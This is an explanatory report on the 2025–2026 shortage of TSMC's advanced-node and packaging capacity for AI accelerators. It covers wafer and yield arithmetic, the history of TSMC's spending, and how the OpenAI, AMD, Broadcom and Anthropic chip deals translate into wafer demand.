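# Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more TSMC capacity, and why TSMC could not meet them

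## How AI chips are ordered and made

On 14 January 2026 the technology news site The Information reported in *TSMC Can't Make AI Chips Fast Enough* that the American chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom had asked Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for more production capacity. TSMC told both that it could not give them as much as they wanted.

Foundries manufacture chips that other companies design, and TSMC is the largest. Nvidia and Broadcom wanted more of its capacity to make AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Google develops its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), with Broadcom. Nvidia, Google and Broadcom don't own factories that could make these chips, so the number of accelerators that reach data centers each year depends heavily on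 how much TSMC can produce.

### From design to wafer

Engineers design an accelerator for one node, or generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's recent nodes are called N7, N5, N3 and N2. The numbers once referred to a length in nanometers but are now mainly labels. A lower number means smaller transistors and less electricity for the same calculation. A design for N5 needs substantial rework before it can be made on an N3 production line, and moving it to another foundry takes even longer. In January 2026, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a chip designer needs two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully, and another one to two years to bring an approved product up to volume (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

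TSMC counts every process of 7 nanometers and below as "advanced", and these brought in 77 percent of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025. They differ widely in age, and the AI shortage of 2026 centered on one of them, N3. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that all the main accelerator families were moving to N3 that year. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use versions of it, as do many phone and laptop processors, so competing companies wait for the same production lines.

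The factory, called a fab, builds up chips layer by layer on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimeters across. Lithography machines project each layer's pattern onto the wafer one rectangle at a time, and each rectangle can be at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. Nvidia's H100, its leading accelerator in 2023, was already close to that limit at 814 square millimeters, according to *AI Capacity Constraints*, an earlier SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023). To make a bigger processor, a designer has to join two or more pieces of silicon, as Nvidia has done since its Blackwell generation.

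Each piece cut from the wafer is a die. The front end is the work up to the finished wafer, and the back end is the cutting, packaging and testing that follow. Foundries measure front-end capacity in wafers per month. A customer asking TSMC for more capacity is asking for a larger allocation, which is the share of wafers or packaging capacity that TSMC promises to that customer.

### How many accelerators one wafer yields

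A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer. With $d$ for the wafer's diameter and $S$ for the area of one die:

$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, estimated by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300-millimeter wafer and a die of 800 square millimeters, the first term is 88.4 and the second is 23.6, which leaves about 65 dies. If each accelerator uses two dies, one wafer supplies enough for about 32 accelerators. Real counts are a little lower because the saw needs a gap between dies and the outermost few millimeters of a wafer are unusable.

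Defects lower the count much further. Yield is the fraction of dies that work, and the simplest model of it assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

$$Y = e^{-SD}$$

Here $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and yield falls exponentially with die area. The table applies the model to the same 8-square-centimeter die, using illustrative defect densities.

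| Defects per square centimeter | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Two-die accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 43 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 45% | 29 | 14 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 13 | 6 |

A million such accelerators would take about 31,000 wafers if every die worked, about 46,000 at a yield of 67 percent, and about 69,000 at 45 percent. Raising yield therefore increases the supply of chips just as a new production line would, and it takes less time.

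Defects ruin a much smaller share of phone chips. A wafer fits about 640 dies of 100 square millimeters, and at 0.10 defects per square centimeter about 580 of them work. The accelerator die has eight times the area, but a wafer yields only a twentieth as many working ones.

Designers reduce the loss by putting spare computing units on the die and switching off the damaged ones. Many dies with a defect can therefore still be sold, and the model above underestimates the number of usable dies for such chips. Designers also test dies before joining them. If a manufacturer paired untested dies at a yield of 67 percent, both dies would work in only 45 percent of pairs, and the wafer would yield about 14 accelerators instead of 21.

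### Packaging, memory and the finished server

Before a working die can be used in a data center, it needs memory that can supply data faster than ordinary memory modules on a circuit board can. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of eight or more memory dies stacked on a base die that controls them, with vertical connections running through the silicon. Three companies make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In the generation that Patel and colleagues described, each stack exchanged data over 1,024 parallel lines, compared with 64 for a standard server module.

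The many lines between the accelerator die and its HBM stacks have to be very short and close together, which requires special packaging. TSMC's main method is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). TSMC sets the die and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries the wiring between them. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects the package to a circuit board. An H100 package has one accelerator die and six places for memory. In the 80-gigabyte version, five of those places hold 16-gigabyte stacks, and a blank piece of silicon can fill the sixth to keep the package rigid.

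Packaging is also physically difficult. The interposer has to be several times larger than the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, so TSMC stitches several exposures together. The silicon is only about a tenth of a millimeter thick and can crack as interposers get larger. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* in April 2026, Wei named warping and heat among the hard problems of very large packages.

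Contract manufacturers then build the packages into servers, together with CPUs, network chips, power supplies and cooling. One Nvidia system joins 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs in a liquid-cooled unit. These supporting chips also require wafers. Chiam and colleagues list the CPU and switch chips of Nvidia's Rubin systems among the products made on N3, and TSMC says the node is also used for HBM base dies. Counting only accelerator dies therefore understates how many wafers a data center requires.

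A company can finish only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows, whether that is dies, memory or packaging. For example, if each accelerator needs two dies and eight HBM stacks, a company with a million good dies, 3.2 million stacks and packaging for 450,000 units has enough dies for 500,000 accelerators but enough memory for only 400,000. It ships 400,000 and stores the 200,000 leftover dies. Without more memory, extra wafers would only add to the unused dies.

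In 2023, demand for phone and PC chips was weak and TSMC was using less than 70 percent of its N5 capacity, so Nvidia had no trouble getting wafers for the H100. CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were scarce. Nvidia ordered wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them almost fully processed, in what the industry calls a die bank, until it could package them.

Chiam and colleagues found that by March 2026, N3 wafers had replaced CoWoS packaging as the main bottleneck. CoWoS was tight but easing, since TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not supply. The researchers expected that any customer that got more wafers would then need to find more HBM. A month later, however, Wei still called packaging very tight and said TSMC was working with outside packaging firms to add capacity.

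### Who places the orders

Nvidia orders its own chips. It is a "fabless" company, meaning it designs and sells chips but pays other companies to make them. The Business section of its 2026 annual report lists TSMC and Samsung as suppliers of wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of memory; and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the companies that assemble and test the final products. Nvidia buys some components itself, including memory and substrates, but leaves most raw materials to its suppliers.

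The same chapter describes how Nvidia secures its place in the queue. When Nvidia is growing, it may place non-cancellable orders earlier than it used to and pay premiums or deposits. These terms shift part of the risk from supplier to buyer, because Nvidia still owes the money if the demand fails to appear.

Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, which places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, according to The Information. When Google wants more TPUs, TSMC receives a larger order from Broadcom. This is why the January 2026 report names Broadcom alongside Nvidia. Some of the demand for TPUs comes from other AI developers, such as Anthropic.

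The companies that TSMC calls its "customers' customers" are mainly cloud service providers, which operate large data centers and buy accelerators or have them designed. In January 2026 Wei said that these companies were contacting TSMC directly to request capacity. These requests can persuade TSMC that the demand is real, but the wafers still go to the chip company that ordered them.

Wei expressed no preference between GPUs and custom chips such as TPUs. When an analyst asked him in October 2025, on TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), whether it mattered which kind of chip the demand came from, he answered that both use TSMC's leading-edge processes and that TSMC supports both.

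### How TSMC decides what to build

TSMC has more than 500 customers and talks to them about future products at least two to three years before production. It says it needs this much lead time because its processes are becoming more complex. The conversations give it an unusually wide view of what the electronics industry plans to make. Several teams inside the company then estimate demand in two ways. They forecast from the bottom up by adding together what individual customers expect to order. They also forecast from the top down by starting with the size of a whole market, such as AI computing or smartphones, and working out how much silicon it could absorb.

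Each method helps catch errors in the other. Customers' forecasts can overlap. Nvidia and Broadcom may both count on sales to a cloud company that has yet to choose between GPUs and TPUs, though it will fill its data center only once. Customers who expect to receive less than they request also have a reason to request more than they need. A market-wide estimate puts a limit on the total of these forecasts, but it can also be wrong because it depends on a judgment about how fast a new market will grow.

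In October 2025, Wei told analysts that AI applications were at an early stage and that accurate forecasts were very difficult. TSMC had previously relied on its customers and internal studies. For AI, it also began asking its customers' customers how they used the technology in products such as search engines and social media, and formed its own view of the likely growth.

TSMC is cautious because most of the cost of a wafer lies in buildings and machines that it has already paid for, and those cost nearly as much idle as busy. The company spent 167 billion US dollars on capital investment in the five years to 2025. When its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, listed the factors besides price that had raised TSMC's profitability, he put high utilization, the share of capacity in use, first. The financial risk also grows with each new node. Huang said that capacity for a thousand N2 wafers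 a month costs substantially more than the same capacity on N3, and that the later A14 process will cost more again.

When utilization of TSMC's N5 capacity fell below 70 percent in 2023, Nvidia got somewhat better prices for helping to fill the gap, according to Patel and colleagues. A foundry that plans for full fabs avoids such discounts but has little spare capacity when demand exceeds the forecast. TSMC bears the cost of any fab it builds and cannot fill. When it builds too little, it loses some sales, but its customers and the cloud companies they supply lose the use of chips worth many times the price of the wafers.

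Supply on the older nodes was also limited because TSMC historically stopped adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target, and used new buildings for the next node. In October 2025, when N3 capacity was already tight, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, still intended to use new buildings for N2 and to support N3 by adjusting existing lines.

### Why output barely moves within a year

Asked repeatedly about more supply, Wei said there are no shortcuts. A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, so a decision to build adds its full capacity only after three to five years. He expected the $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC planned to spend in 2026 to add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little in 2027.

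Adding capacity is slow because the work has to be done in order. A fab needs a cleanroom, a very large hall with filtered air and tightly controlled conditions, before anyone can install machines in it. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues identified cleanroom space as the reason TSMC could not start more N3 wafers. The machines come next, from a small group of suppliers that have their own backlogs, and engineers must then tune the process until yields are acceptable. TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how long this takes even after the building is finished. Construction was complete by January 2026, and TSMC planned to install the machines that year. It expected high-volume production only in the second half of 2027, even after bringing the date forward.

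In the meantime, TSMC can increase output from its existing fabs by processing more wafers on the same machines, converting N5 equipment to N3, and sending individual process steps to fabs built for another node. It has arranged for its N7, N5 and N3 fabs to share steps in this way. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to lift N3 output above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

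However, moving machines from N5 to N3 reduces capacity on a line that AI customers also use. Nvidia's H100 came from the same fab complex as TSMC's N5 and N4 chips. The H100's Blackwell successors, also made on a 4-nanometer-class process, were still due to ship in larger numbers than Rubin during 2026.

Packaging is more flexible because outside firms such as ASE and Amkor can take on CoWoS work, and Intel offers a competing method. But a customer that wants to move an N3 design to Samsung or Intel must first spend years adapting it to a different process. Chiam and colleagues concluded that, until new fabs open, a company can get a larger allocation of N3 wafers only if another customer gives some up.

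## Why TSMC's capacity fell behind demand, 2021 to mid-2025

TSMC's production capacity in January 2026 resulted from investment decisions it had made years earlier. Its spending on fabs peaked in 2022, fell for two years while AI demand was growing rapidly, and passed its 2022 level only in 2025.

### The pandemic boom

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people bought more laptops and other electronics, cloud companies added servers, and many industries ran short of chips. TSMC responded in 2021 with a plan to spend $100 billion over three years, as Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs recalled on TSMC's January 2026 earnings call. TSMC reported shipping the equivalent of 14.2 million 300-millimeter wafers in 2021 and 15.3 million in 2022. Its revenue grew by a third in 2022.

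TSMC carried out nearly all of the plan, spending a little over $96 billion from 2021 to 2023. But annual spending reached $36.3 billion in 2022 and then fell by 16 percent.

### The slump of 2023

Customers had built up stocks of chips during the shortage. When phone and PC sales weakened in 2022, these customers used up their stocks before ordering more. In January 2023, TSMC blamed a weak quarter on soft demand and this "inventory adjustment", forecast a worse quarter to follow, and set a budget of $32 billion to $36 billion for the year (TSMC, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) described the lower budget as a response to the fall in revenue TSMC expected for the first half.

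TSMC spent less than the bottom of that range. TSMC (2024) reported capital spending of $9.9 billion in the first quarter of 2023, $8.2 billion in the second, $7.1 billion in the third and $5.2 billion in the fourth. Wafer shipments for the year fell 21 percent to 12.0 million. Revenue fell only 9 percent, because a larger share of the wafers came from expensive new nodes.

TSMC doesn't publish utilization for each node, but its totals suggest that it used roughly 71 to 75 percent of its overall capacity in 2023, which it put at 16 to 17 million wafers in its 2024 annual report. This is consistent with the estimate by Patel and colleagues that N5 was running below 70 percent in mid-2023.

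The 2023 accounts also show why a foundry fears empty fabs. Depreciation and amortization, the yearly charge for buildings and machines already bought, rose by 22 percent to 532 billion New Taiwan dollars while shipments fell. Per wafer shipped, the charge rose from about NT$28,700 in 2022 to about NT$44,300 in 2023. TSMC's gross margin fell by more than five percentage points, mainly because of lower utilization and the cost of starting N3.

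AI demand was still too small to fill the gap. Revenue from TSMC's high-performance computing category, which includes AI accelerators as well as PC and server processors, was flat in 2023. Based on that year's orders, TSMC had little reason to rush to build more wafer capacity.

### Spending against revenue

TSMC kept spending low in 2024 too. It planned to spend $28 billion to $32 billion that year and expected revenue to grow by 21 to 26 percent, according to the market research firm TrendForce. In January 2024, Wei told analysts that the budget was "big money" and would pay for N3 and N2 capacity (Insider Monkey, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). Revenue then grew by 30 percent, to $90.1 billion, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

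| Year | Capital spending (US$ billion) | Revenue (US$ billion) | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 30 | about 57 | about 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.5 | 69.3 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122 | 34% |

The 2021 spending figure is calculated by subtracting the other four years' spending from TSMC's five-year total of $167 billion. The 2021 revenue figure is calculated from 2022 revenue and the 33.5 percent growth rate for 2022 given in Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*.

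On TSMC's October 2025 earnings call, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan told management that revenue had grown 50 percent since the previous peak in 2022, while capital spending had grown only about 10 percent. In earlier cycles, TSMC had raised spending sharply ahead of a new node.

His numbers are correct. In the four quarters to September 2025, TSMC took in about $116 billion, 52 percent more than in 2022. For 2025 as a whole, revenue was 61 percent above the 2022 level and capital spending was 13 percent above it. Comparing only the two peak years also leaves out the dip in capital spending between them. Had TSMC held spending at the 2022 level, it would have invested about $12 billion more over 2023 and 2024. Because fabs take years to build, TSMC would have had to start building then to add capacity for 2026 and 2027.

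The comparison with revenue is less informative than it looks, though, because revenue grew while wafer shipments did not. TSMC expected to ship 14 to 15 million wafers in 2025, fewer than in 2022. Revenue per wafer shipped, including packaging, increased from about $5,000 to more than $8,000 as customers moved to newer nodes and prices rose. Revenue can grow this way without a matching rise in investment. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, replied to Hariharan that if TSMC did its job right, revenue should grow faster than capital spending.

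Not all of the money buys capacity that AI customers can use. TSMC assigned about 70 percent of its 2025 budget, or roughly $29 billion, to advanced nodes. The rest went to specialty processes, such as those for car chips and image sensors, and to packaging, testing and other items. Each new node also costs more per wafer of capacity, so $40.9 billion in 2025 bought less than the same sum would have bought in 2022.

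Chiam and colleagues put more weight on timing. They note that the AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's spending did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025. They conclude that the company was caught unprepared. In 2026, that judgment became part of a wider dispute over TSMC's caution.

### Packaging runs short first

In 2023, accelerators used a very small share of TSMC's wafers. Patel and colleagues reported in July that Nvidia was raising H100 shipments to more than 400,000 a quarter. A wafer holds about 63 H100 dies, of which about 42 would work, assuming 0.05 defects per square centimeter. At that yield, 400,000 GPUs take about 9,500 wafers. TSMC shipped 2.9 million wafers of all kinds in the third quarter of 2023, so the H100 accounted for about a third of one percent. Even if the true yield was much lower, a foundry with idle N5 lines could easily have supplied enough wafers.

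CoWoS had no such reserve, because the phone and PC chips whose sales had collapsed did not use it. Accelerators already took most CoWoS output and most of the world's high-bandwidth memory before the surge in orders. Patel and colleagues estimated that accelerators had absorbed all the slack by the first quarter of 2023. Interposers are also so large that few fit on a wafer.

Demand surged quickly. Wei said a customer had called within the previous two days to ask for a big increase in packaging capacity, and that TSMC was still evaluating the request. The H100 was sold out until the first quarter of 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, the GPU shortage kept OpenAI from deploying models that could handle images and longer texts. More packaging alone would not have ended the shortage, because only SK Hynix was shipping HBM3, the type of memory the H100 used, in volume.

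In June 2023 TSMC opened a 14.3-hectare packaging fab at Zhunan in northern Taiwan, larger than all its other packaging fabs combined. Patel and colleagues thought its cleanroom could eventually hold equipment for a million wafers a year across several packaging methods, but TSMC had yet to install most of the machines. In the meantime it could borrow equipment from a simpler kind of packaging, used for phone chips, that shares several steps with CoWoS, such as plating, grinding and molding.

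CoWoS itself was also changing. TSMC was nearing the size limit of its silicon interposers. A newer version, CoWoS-L, replaces the silicon interposer with an organic layer that has small silicon bridges embedded in it, which allows larger packages. Wei later said that TSMC's packaging methods had a lot in common but also many differences. Capacity for one version was therefore only partly useful for another.

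Packaging grew fast over the next two years. It accounted for about 8 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10 percent in 2025, according to Huang. Those shares imply that packaging revenue rose from about $7 billion to more than $12 billion. TSMC had once spent less than a tenth of its capital budget on packaging. By 2025 it was spending 10 to 20 percent on packaging, testing, mask making and related work combined.

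Demand grew just as quickly. In July 2025, on TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Hariharan reminded Wei of an earlier remark that CoWoS supply would probably come into balance in 2026. Wei said that analysts had misunderstood him and that he no longer wanted to use the word "balance". He said TSMC was trying to narrow the gap and was building many new packaging facilities. In October, Hariharan observed that even the doubling of CoWoS capacity Wei had spoken of the year before did not seem to be enough.

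### The limit moves to wafers

By then wafers were scarce as well. Wei said in the July call that N5 was very tight and N3 tighter still, and that he expected this to last a couple of years. All of TSMC's processes of 7 nanometers and below were short of capacity. The company as a whole still had some spare capacity, since its expected shipments for 2025 were 78 to 88 percent of its stated capacity. Wei's account implies that the idle lines were mostly at older nodes, which cannot make accelerators.

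TSMC had long relied on a regular sequence of customers. Phone companies took the first output of a new node and left capacity for others when they moved on. Designers of computing chips followed one or two nodes behind. This sequence was upset partly because phone, PC and server customers kept arriving at each node for longer than before. Sunny Lin of UBS pointed out in January 2026 that a node's revenue now peaked in its fourth or fifth year instead of its second or third. Wei agreed that a "second wave" and "third wave" of customers were sustaining demand. N5 brought in 26 percent of wafer revenue in 2022 and 36 percent of a much larger total in 2025.

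AI companies also began moving to new nodes sooner. Wei said in July 2025 that data centers were running into limits on electricity, so a process that did the same work with less power had become much more valuable. Most AI chips were still made on 4-nanometer processes, part of the N5 family, and he expected them to switch to N3 within about two years.

N3 had started slowly. Chiam and colleagues say that the first version had poor yields and was expensive for the improvement it offered, and that adoption widened with a cheaper variant, N3E. N3 supplied 6 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2023 and 24 percent in 2025. The weak start coincided with the slump, which probably made a large early expansion of N3 harder to justify. By the time AI companies needed the node, TSMC was reserving its new buildings for N2.

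TSMC's remaining option was to convert existing lines from one node to another. According to Wei, neighboring advanced nodes share about 85 to 90 percent of their tools, which makes conversion much easier, though not free. TSMC was using N7 lines to support N5 production and converting N5 lines to N3. Asked whether customers might bring orders forward, Wei said that an N3 wafer spends about four months in the fab and that TSMC had already filled its schedule.

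Even so, in July TSMC left its 2025 capital budget at $38 billion to $42 billion while raising its forecast for that year's revenue growth to about 30 percent. Lin asked whether this reflected caution or a physical limit on how fast TSMC could build. Huang replied that TSMC would not hesitate to invest where it saw business, but that its capacity plans also took economic uncertainty into account. Wei was worried about tariffs, and the company's guidance implied that revenue would fall in the fourth quarter. Revenue rose that quarter and grew 36 percent for the year.

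At the time, TSMC's long-term forecast had revenue from AI accelerators growing by about 45 percent a year from 2024 to 2029, a more than sixfold increase. Brett Simpson of Arete Research doubted that the company had enough capacity even for the following year. Technology companies were announcing data centers that would need gigawatts of electricity, including a large one from Meta that week. Asked whether TSMC could meet the demand in 2026, Wei said only that it was working very hard to narrow the gap.

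## The data center and chip deals of autumn 2025

Between 22 September and 13 October 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced agreements with three chip companies for at least 26 gigawatts of AI hardware. In the same months, Google was increasing TPU production for its own use and for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. TSMC was expected to make nearly all these chips. But only some of the agreements were firm orders, and most of the hardware was due in 2027 or later.

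In these deals, a gigawatt measures the electrical power that a data center can draw. One gigawatt is enough for as many as 750,000 American homes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Buyers use the unit because electricity limits how much hardware they can install. They also use it because often neither side knows yet how many chips the project will need, according to Phil Burr of the British chip company Lumai in Engadget's *OpenAI's recent chip deals heap more pressure on TSMC*.

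### OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom

| Supplier | Announced | Size | Form of agreement | Schedule announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 22 September 2025 | At least 10 GW | Letter of intent | First gigawatt in the second half of 2026 |
| AMD | 6 October 2025 | 6 GW | Definitive agreement | First gigawatt to start in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | 13 October 2025 | 10 GW | Term sheet, alongside existing development and supply agreements | Second half of 2026 to the end of 2029 |

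The Nvidia agreement involved the most money and was the least binding. It was a letter of intent, which records what two companies hope to agree on and normally obliges neither to buy or sell. OpenAI (2025) said when it announced the partnership that the 10 gigawatts represented millions of GPUs, starting with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt went into operation. The two companies expected to settle the details within weeks.

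Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told an investor conference on 2 December that Nvidia and OpenAI still had no definitive agreement (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). OpenAI was getting its Nvidia hardware through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia had told investors to expect about $500 billion of demand for Blackwell and Rubin systems in 2025 and 2026, and Kress said this figure included nothing from the new agreement. Nvidia therefore had very large demand to meet in 2026 even without the OpenAI deal.

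AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, had a signed contract with OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) described it as a definitive agreement covering several years and several generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs. The first gigawatt would use the MI450 series. The announcement gave no dates for the other five gigawatts.

AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares on fixed terms, for up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns the first part when it deploys the first gigawatt, and further parts as its purchases rise to six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones. The warrant gives OpenAI a reason to complete its purchases and a benefit that an ordinary chip buyer would not have. AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, expected the agreement to bring AMD tens of billions of dollars.

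OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom covered accelerators that OpenAI would design for itself. The two companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips. In October, OpenAI (2025) announced that they had also signed a term sheet, a summary of the main points of a future contract, for complete racks containing the accelerators and Broadcom's networking equipment. Broadcom did not invest in OpenAI or give it shares (Fortune, 2025). Burr expected Broadcom to assemble much of the chip from circuit designs it already owned, following OpenAI's specification.

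OpenAI's deal with Broadcom gave TSMC a second large source of orders from Broadcom, in addition to Google's TPUs. OpenAI could have Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom compete on price and design, but its supply was less varied than it seemed because all three depended on TSMC.

### Google's TPUs and Anthropic's orders

Google needed TPUs for its own AI models and products, and had begun to supply more to outside companies. Anthropic, the largest known outside customer, announced on 23 October 2025 that it would use up to one million TPUs under an expanded agreement with Google Cloud, worth tens of billions of dollars. It expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026.

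"Up to one million" is a maximum, but Broadcom soon disclosed orders that made part of this demand much more certain. In September 2025 its chief executive, Hock Tan, had told investors about an order worth more than $10 billion from an unnamed customer. On 11 December he identified the customer as Anthropic, which was buying racks of Google's seventh-generation TPU. He added that Anthropic had placed another order, worth $11 billion, for delivery in late 2026.

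The two orders together were small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's plans. But they were stronger evidence of how many wafers Broadcom would need in 2026, because they had a buyer, a product and a price, and the second had a delivery date about a year away.

Chiam and colleagues report that Google's seventh-generation TPU was also in production on N3, TSMC's scarcest node, during 2025, before Nvidia and Amazon had moved their accelerators there. The next generation would stay on N3, so Google could not relieve the pressure by moving to N2. Demand for TPUs was growing quickly, and Chiam and colleagues expected a huge increase in shipments in 2026, for Google itself and for Anthropic and other customers. By March 2026, financial analysts had roughly doubled their forecasts of Google's capital spending for the year, mainly because of data centers and servers.

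### How many wafers a gigawatt requires

Converting gigawatts to wafers takes two steps: finding how many accelerators a gigawatt can power, and then finding how many wafers those accelerators need.

In August 2026, Nvidia provided a figure for the first step when it described a planned data center for OpenAI in Ohio. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that 4.25 gigawatts of capacity would hold about 1.5 million GPUs, which is about 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt, or 2.8 kilowatts for each. The 2.8 kilowatts includes each GPU's share of the processors, network equipment and other electronics around it.

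Nvidia counts only the power that reaches computing equipment, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Nvidia (2026) says that the Ohio project will need at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation to support 8 gigawatts of computing. If a company's announced gigawatt instead covers the whole site, the number of GPUs it can power falls by a fifth, to about 282,000. OpenAI did not specify which measure it was using in its autumn 2025 announcements.

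Burr suggested a rougher method to Engadget, which divides the total power by the power of one chip, halves the result to allow for cooling, and takes off another 10 percent. For a chip that draws 1,000 watts, this gives 450,000 chips per gigawatt. Burr allows one watt of cooling for every watt of computing, which is much too high for the Ohio site, where all the overhead is about a quarter of a watt. But halving also leaves room for the other electronics, which he does not count separately, so the method is a reasonable check on the order of magnitude.

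The second step uses the dies-per-wafer calculation from the beginning of this account, which assumed two 800-square-millimeter dies per accelerator. The last row of the table replaces it with an estimate for Nvidia's Rubin. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could instead supply about 700,000 Rubin GPUs, which is about 156,000 wafers per million GPUs.

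| Assumption | Wafers per million GPUs | Wafers per gigawatt | Wafers for 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every die works | 31,000 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 67% of dies work | 46,000 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 45% of dies work | 69,000 | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| Estimate for Rubin from Chiam and colleagues | 156,000 | 55,000 | 550,000 |

The first three rows count only the main accelerator dies. They leave out CPUs, network switches, the base dies under the memory stacks and any smaller dies in the GPU package. They also don't account for sales of partly damaged dies, which would reduce the number of wafers needed. The Rubin estimate is more than three times the middle row, probably partly because of lower yield and partly because a Rubin system contains other N3 chips, including its CPU and switch chips. The Rubin estimate is a better guide to how much TSMC capacity an Nvidia data center needs,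 while the simple calculation is closer to a minimum.

Applying Nvidia's Ohio figure to Rubin adds some uncertainty, because the Ohio site won't open until 2028 and will use later GPUs. If those GPUs contain more than two large dies, each GPU will need more silicon than the calculation assumes.

Anthropic's requirement can be estimated from the same study. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the same quarter of the smartphone wafers would yield about 1.5 million seventh-generation TPUs, which works out to roughly 73,000 wafers per million TPUs. If Anthropic took all one million TPUs and they drew "well over" a gigawatt, a gigawatt of TPUs would need fewer than 73,000 wafers. That is in the same range as the Rubin estimate, even though a gigawatt powers far more TPUs than Rubin GPUs.

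Chiam and colleagues expected AI to use just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026, and smartphones and PC processors to use most of the rest. Since the smartphone share was 437,000 wafers, total output would have to be about 1.1 million or more. One gigawatt of Rubin systems would take up to 5 percent of that. If all 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's agreements needed as many N3 wafers per gigawatt as Rubin does, they would require about 1.4 million, more than the estimated minimum output for 2026.

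The compute dies in AMD's MI400 generation, which includes the MI450, use TSMC's N2 process, although other parts of the package use its 3-nanometer process, N3. OpenAI's own chip also uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

### Wei's $50 billion per gigawatt

On TSMC's October 2025 earnings call, Krish Sankar of TD Cowen asked how much one gigawatt was worth to TSMC in wafers or revenue. Wei replied that customers spoke of investing about $50 billion per gigawatt. He declined to give TSMC's share, saying that it varied between designs and that an AI system now contained many chips instead of one.

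At an illustrative price of $20,000 per N3 wafer, the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin systems would cost $1.1 billion, or about 2 percent of the $50 billion. That price is well above the average of about $8,000 per wafer that TSMC earned across all its nodes. TSMC would receive somewhat more with packaging included, but wafers are such a small part of the cost of a data center that raising their price would do little to reduce demand.

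Later figures fit Wei's estimate fairly well. Nvidia expected $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of hardware in the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At the top of that range, a total cost of $50 billion per gigawatt would leave little for buildings, power and other companies' equipment. The total has probably risen since Wei spoke, or his customers were describing cheaper systems.

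### Why the totals overstated demand for 2026

The 26 gigawatts were spread over many years. Under the announced schedules, Nvidia would supply one gigawatt in the second half of 2026 and AMD would begin supplying another. Broadcom would also begin deliveries then but gave no quantity for the year. At the Rubin rate, two gigawatts would need about 110,000 wafers, compared with 1.4 million for all 26. Some of the 110,000 would be N2 wafers for AMD.

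OpenAI also had no certain way to pay. At Wei's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, 26 gigawatts would cost $1.3 trillion. In October 2025, Fortune described OpenAI as fast-growing but unprofitable, and said it was often unclear how AI companies would finance the projects they announced. Nvidia's offer to invest in OpenAI, its own customer, added to fears of a bubble. If OpenAI spends Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's GPUs, those sales are a weaker sign of demand than sales to a company that pays out of its own revenue.

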